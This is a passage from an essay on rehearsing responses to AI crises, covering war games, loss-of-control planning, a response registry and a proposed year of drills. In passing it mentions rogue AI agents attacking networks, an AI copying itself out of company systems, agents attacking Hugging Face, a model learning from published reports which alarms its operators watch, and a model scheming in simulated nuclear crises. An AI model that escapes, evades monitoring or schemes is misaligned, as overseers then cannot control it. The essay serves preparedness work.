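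Deciding what to tell a rival is probably the hardest part of a crisis to rehearse. RAND players who blamed China for the cyberattack wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Players who blamed a rogue AI agent wanted China's help to lock down networks, and a government would struggle to do both. Role-play also gives poor evidence about how Beijing would answer. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the mostly American and European players of Intelligence Rising were much less comfortable playing China or Chinese companies. The game's facilitators also doubt that the confident players were accurate. Someone who has negotiated with Chinese officials would be a better stand-in, and a joint exercise with China would be better still.

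### The case for rehearsing now

Mengesha makes the fullest case for early preparation. He argues that even very reliable safeguards will sometimes fail, and that developers' safety policies barely cover what happens then. Nuclear regulators and health agencies learned to coordinate over decades, partly from disasters, but AI incidents may be too severe and too fast for anyone to learn that way. Without preparation, companies and governments would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis, or without knowing how the others were reasoning.

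Others also argue for preparing in advance for the loss of control of an AI system. Gruetzemacher says researchers have written a great deal about preventing this and very little about what to do afterwards. He proposes work on containing the system and on infrastructure and institutions that would limit the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for governments to develop emergency protocols before an incident. Neither proposal requires predicting when an incident will happen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that counter-terrorism and pandemic planners already prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know.

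The pandemic comparison is worrying, however, because British and American officials fixed few of the problems their exercises exposed. Starting early gives an institution more time to act on what an exercise finds, but it doesn't give the institution a stronger reason to act.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do and what would trigger it. The registry's staff would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might get government contracts or access to public computers for a good plan, and lose a deposit if its trigger occurred and it did nothing. Nobody faced that kind of penalty over the Cygnus lessons. The registry would also need a government willing to impose the penalty and companies that filed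 their true intentions.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a financial exercise instead. The American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Like a bank stress test, this would produce a dollar figure, which is harder to ignore than a complaint about poor communication. But the figure would depend on the disaster officials chose to imagine, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's stress test results depended on the house prices the tests assumed.

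### The case that the period is too unlike anything rehearsed

After the Institute for Security and Technology's game, Peter Huang doubted that anyone could write a manual for such events. Mengesha wants more preparation, but some of his reasons support that doubt. Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks have fairly clear boundaries, whereas an AI model might copy itself out of a company's systems and then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was.

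Even the basic categories of AI incidents are unsettled. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon, two officials at the American standards agency NIST, proposed in *AI Incident Management* separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. An incident could easily look like one and turn out to be the other. Landman's experiment with pilots also supports the sceptics, because varied practice helped with new forms of a familiar problem but not with an unrelated surprise.

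People who run the games reply that their aim is, as Girven says of RAND's sessions, "not prediction but preparedness". The best support for this comes from the players, who identified what they called "no-regret" actions, worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Mengesha likewise recommends testing plans against hundreds of imagined futures and keeping the plans that work in many of them.

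This answers the objection for simple actions, such as revoking access and telephoning a government, because companies will need to take them in almost any serious incident. The answer is weaker for elaborate scenarios, because a cabinet that has rehearsed one detailed crisis may apply the wrong lesson to another. It also fails if events move faster than people can respond. In that case, a monthly drill would mainly help show which steps a company has to automate.

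### The case that games push players towards a race or a panic

Critics say war games depend too much on their scripts. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that designers tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening opponent, which pulls the game towards the worst case and skews players' decisions. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, add that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not share. They also say researchers usually run a game only a few times, without controlling for differences between groups.

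The best-known AI games are open to this criticism. Intelligence Rising deliberately puts players in a race, and its purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks. After 43 games, the three facilitators said they had become more afraid of a military conflict over AI. They may have learned something true about races, but they had also spent almost 200 hours watching games whose rules they had helped write.

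RAND's Robot Insurgency game could encourage panic. Players learned at the start that 26 people had died in Los Angeles, and uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive measures. Every group then learned that the AI agents were spreading worldwide. No group had to respond to the discovery that the danger was smaller than it had feared, although Hawaii's false missile alert shows how badly officials can handle that discovery.

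Players of Intelligence Rising were free to stop racing, and its facilitators report that at least one player championed safety in almost every game. Rules that set up a race therefore do not force every player to race. Games in which players paused development before reaching AGI often avoided catastrophe, though the facilitators admit that such pauses were perhaps less realistic. The facilitators also decided what the pauses achieved, so these outcomes cannot show that a real pause would work.

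Researchers could test how much the script matters by running 40 two-hour games, randomly giving half the groups a version that mentions a rival close to AGI and the other half the same incident with no rival. If 14 of 20 groups recommended escalation in the race version and six of 20 in the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). The cost would be manageable, since RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says RAND has already run hundreds of simulations. Until somebody does this, governments should be cautious about treating players' choices as a forecast of leaders' decisions.

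### Dated scenarios, secrets and AI participants

AI scenarios go out of date much faster than flood scenarios. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and world politics have not changed much. Players in spring 2025 faced a crisis set in late 2025 or early 2026. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, part of that scenario had become real.

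In a 2020 design of the game Intelligence Rising, its makers had AI progress faster than they expected, to unsettle players, and by 2024 that pace looked surprisingly accurate. But they built the game around large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated startups as occasional shocks. By their own account, startups were producing the best AI systems in 2024. Anyone who had used the game to decide which companies to call would have had an incomplete list. Organisers should give every scenario an expiry date, perhaps six months after they write it, and recheck the contact list each time a scenario expires.

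Secrecy makes joint practice harder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that AI research has become much more secretive, so players who rely on public information probably have a distorted picture of it. Competitors also have good commercial reasons to hide their weaknesses from one another. They can still rehearse working together, since a company can practise warning a rival about a dangerous vulnerability without revealing how it trains its models. In 2024, competitors took part in the same exercise at CISA's invitation. Mengesha's registry would similarly restrict access to each company's detailed plans but make the scenarios widely available.

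Publishing exercise findings puts pressure on whoever has to repair the faults, but in AI it carries an unusual risk. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a future system trained on a published report could learn which alarms its operators watch and how long they take to react. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A sensible precaution would be to publish that each fault exists, who is responsible for it, the deadline and the result of the check, and to give the technical details only to inspectors.

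AI systems may also help run the response. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions, and may come to use it to judge whether a conflict is escalating. In the paper's simulated nuclear crises, Claude managed escalation much like a skilled leader, GPT was biased towards optimism, and Gemini behaved more like a ruthless schemer. A cabinet that rehearses with one model could therefore get quite different advice from another model in a real crisis. If the crisis involves a loss of control, the adviser may even be a copy of the system under suspicion, so teams should hold some exercises with every AI tool switched off.

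Using AI models to play all the parts would make exercises much cheaper, but contributors to War on the Rocks call this a "category error". Games are useful for showing which intelligence people discount, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive, and a game without people cannot show either. An AI-only game could still help organisers find mistakes in a scenario before officials play it.

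### A yearly tabletop against monthly drills

The next table compares three ways for a company to spend roughly the same amount of staff time. All the figures are invented.

| | One four-hour tabletop a year for 16 executives | A one-hour drill every month for a duty team of six | Four one-hour sessions a year for 16 executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of staff time a year | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Chance that the event needs what they rehearsed | 40% | 80% | 70% |
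| Share of the skill they retain | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the company repairs a fault in time | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| All three multiplied | 5% | 34% | 20% |

The drill covers the four actions that almost any serious incident requires, while the yearly tabletop covers one elaborate scenario that may not resemble the actual event. The drill also lets staff check each repair a month later. The figures for retained skill are more favorable to yearly practice than the results of the resuscitation trial were.

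Multiplying the three figures treats an exercise as useful only if the event calls for what people rehearsed, they remember it, and the company has repaired the fault. That is too strict, because a repair helps even if people have forgotten the exercise. The last row is for comparing the programmes, not for estimating how often a response would succeed.

On these figures, the drill is worth seven times as much as the tabletop if a prompt action and a good decision matter equally. The decision may matter more, since a company that takes 20 minutes too long to withdraw an agent's keys may lose some data, whereas a government that wrongly blames China could start a war. If a good decision is worth more than seven times as much as a prompt action, the tabletop is the better use of time.

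The plan in the last column avoids having to choose by spending the same 64 hours of executive time on four short sessions. These sessions cover a decision that recurs in many scenarios, such as whether to stop before the evidence is conclusive, and someone is assigned to fix each fault by a deadline. The result is four times that of the yearly tabletop. Choosing a recurring decision and assigning the repairs each raise it by three-quarters, while the better recall from meeting more often raises it by only a third. A company that cannot get its executives together more often could therefore still improve its yearly tabletop a good deal by making the other two changes.

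### A design for one year

Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* reports advice to define success beforehand and to measure things such as response time and whether staff alert the right people. A security researcher told Hurley that exercises without clear aims turn into "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". An AI developer rehearsing a critical period with a government agency should therefore agree with the agency on the measurements before anyone writes a scenario.

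- **December:** Independent observers test all 12 teams on the four actions without warning. The company then randomly chooses six teams to start drills in January, and the other six wait until July.
- **Every month:** Each team that has started spends an hour on one incident that requires all four actions. The cause changes each time, and staff do not know at first whether an outsider has attacked the system or the system has malfunctioned. In some months it is a false alarm, or somebody gives an improper order.
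- **March, June, September and December:** Executives spend an hour on one decision, namely whether to pause, who may use a dangerous model, what to tell a rival, and when it is safe to restart. In at least one session, stopping should be the worse choice, perhaps because hospitals depend on the system.
- **June:** Observers test all 12 teams again, when only half have had any drills.
- **October:** The company, the agency and an organisation that might be a victim, such as a health service, hold a functional exercise. An opposing force that is free to choose its own methods controls an AI agent on an isolated network.
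- **The following January:** Outsiders choose a new scenario and test everyone without warning. One key person is absent, and the AI tools are switched off.

One named executive would be responsible for fixing each fault found in the rehearsal, with money already set aside and 60 days to finish. Observers would then make staff demonstrate the repair, as FEMA does around nuclear plants. Without a law, the company would have to agree to a penalty, such as losing a deposit if it misses the deadline.

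| What observers record | A sign that the year worked | A sign that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete each of the four actions | In June, trained teams are clearly faster than untrained ones | The two groups are equally fast, or only the announced drills get faster |
| Needless shutdowns and obedience to improper orders | Both become rarer | Teams get faster by stopping everything |
| Faults that staff show they have repaired within 60 days | Most of them, including those that need another organisation's help | The same faults reappear in October |
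| Executives' decisions | They agree on who decides and on what evidence, and do so again in January | They start the argument from the beginning each time |
| Real incidents | Trained teams notify victims and governments sooner | Times in real incidents do not change |

The June comparison of six trained teams with six untrained ones is the most informative part of the design. If drills made no difference, the chance that every trained team would be faster than every untrained one would be 1 in 924. Trained staff may talk to colleagues on untrained teams, which would make the drills look less effective than they are.

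Real incidents would provide evidence about how people behave, which most fields lack. Hospitals may wait decades for a bombing, but the large AI developers have been disclosing several incidents a month. If they logged when staff noticed each incident, who made the decision and when they notified the people affected, researchers could compare trained and untrained teams within a year or two. Most of these incidents would be small, so researchers would learn more about how staff stop an agent and contact others than about whether leaders would choose well in a critical period.
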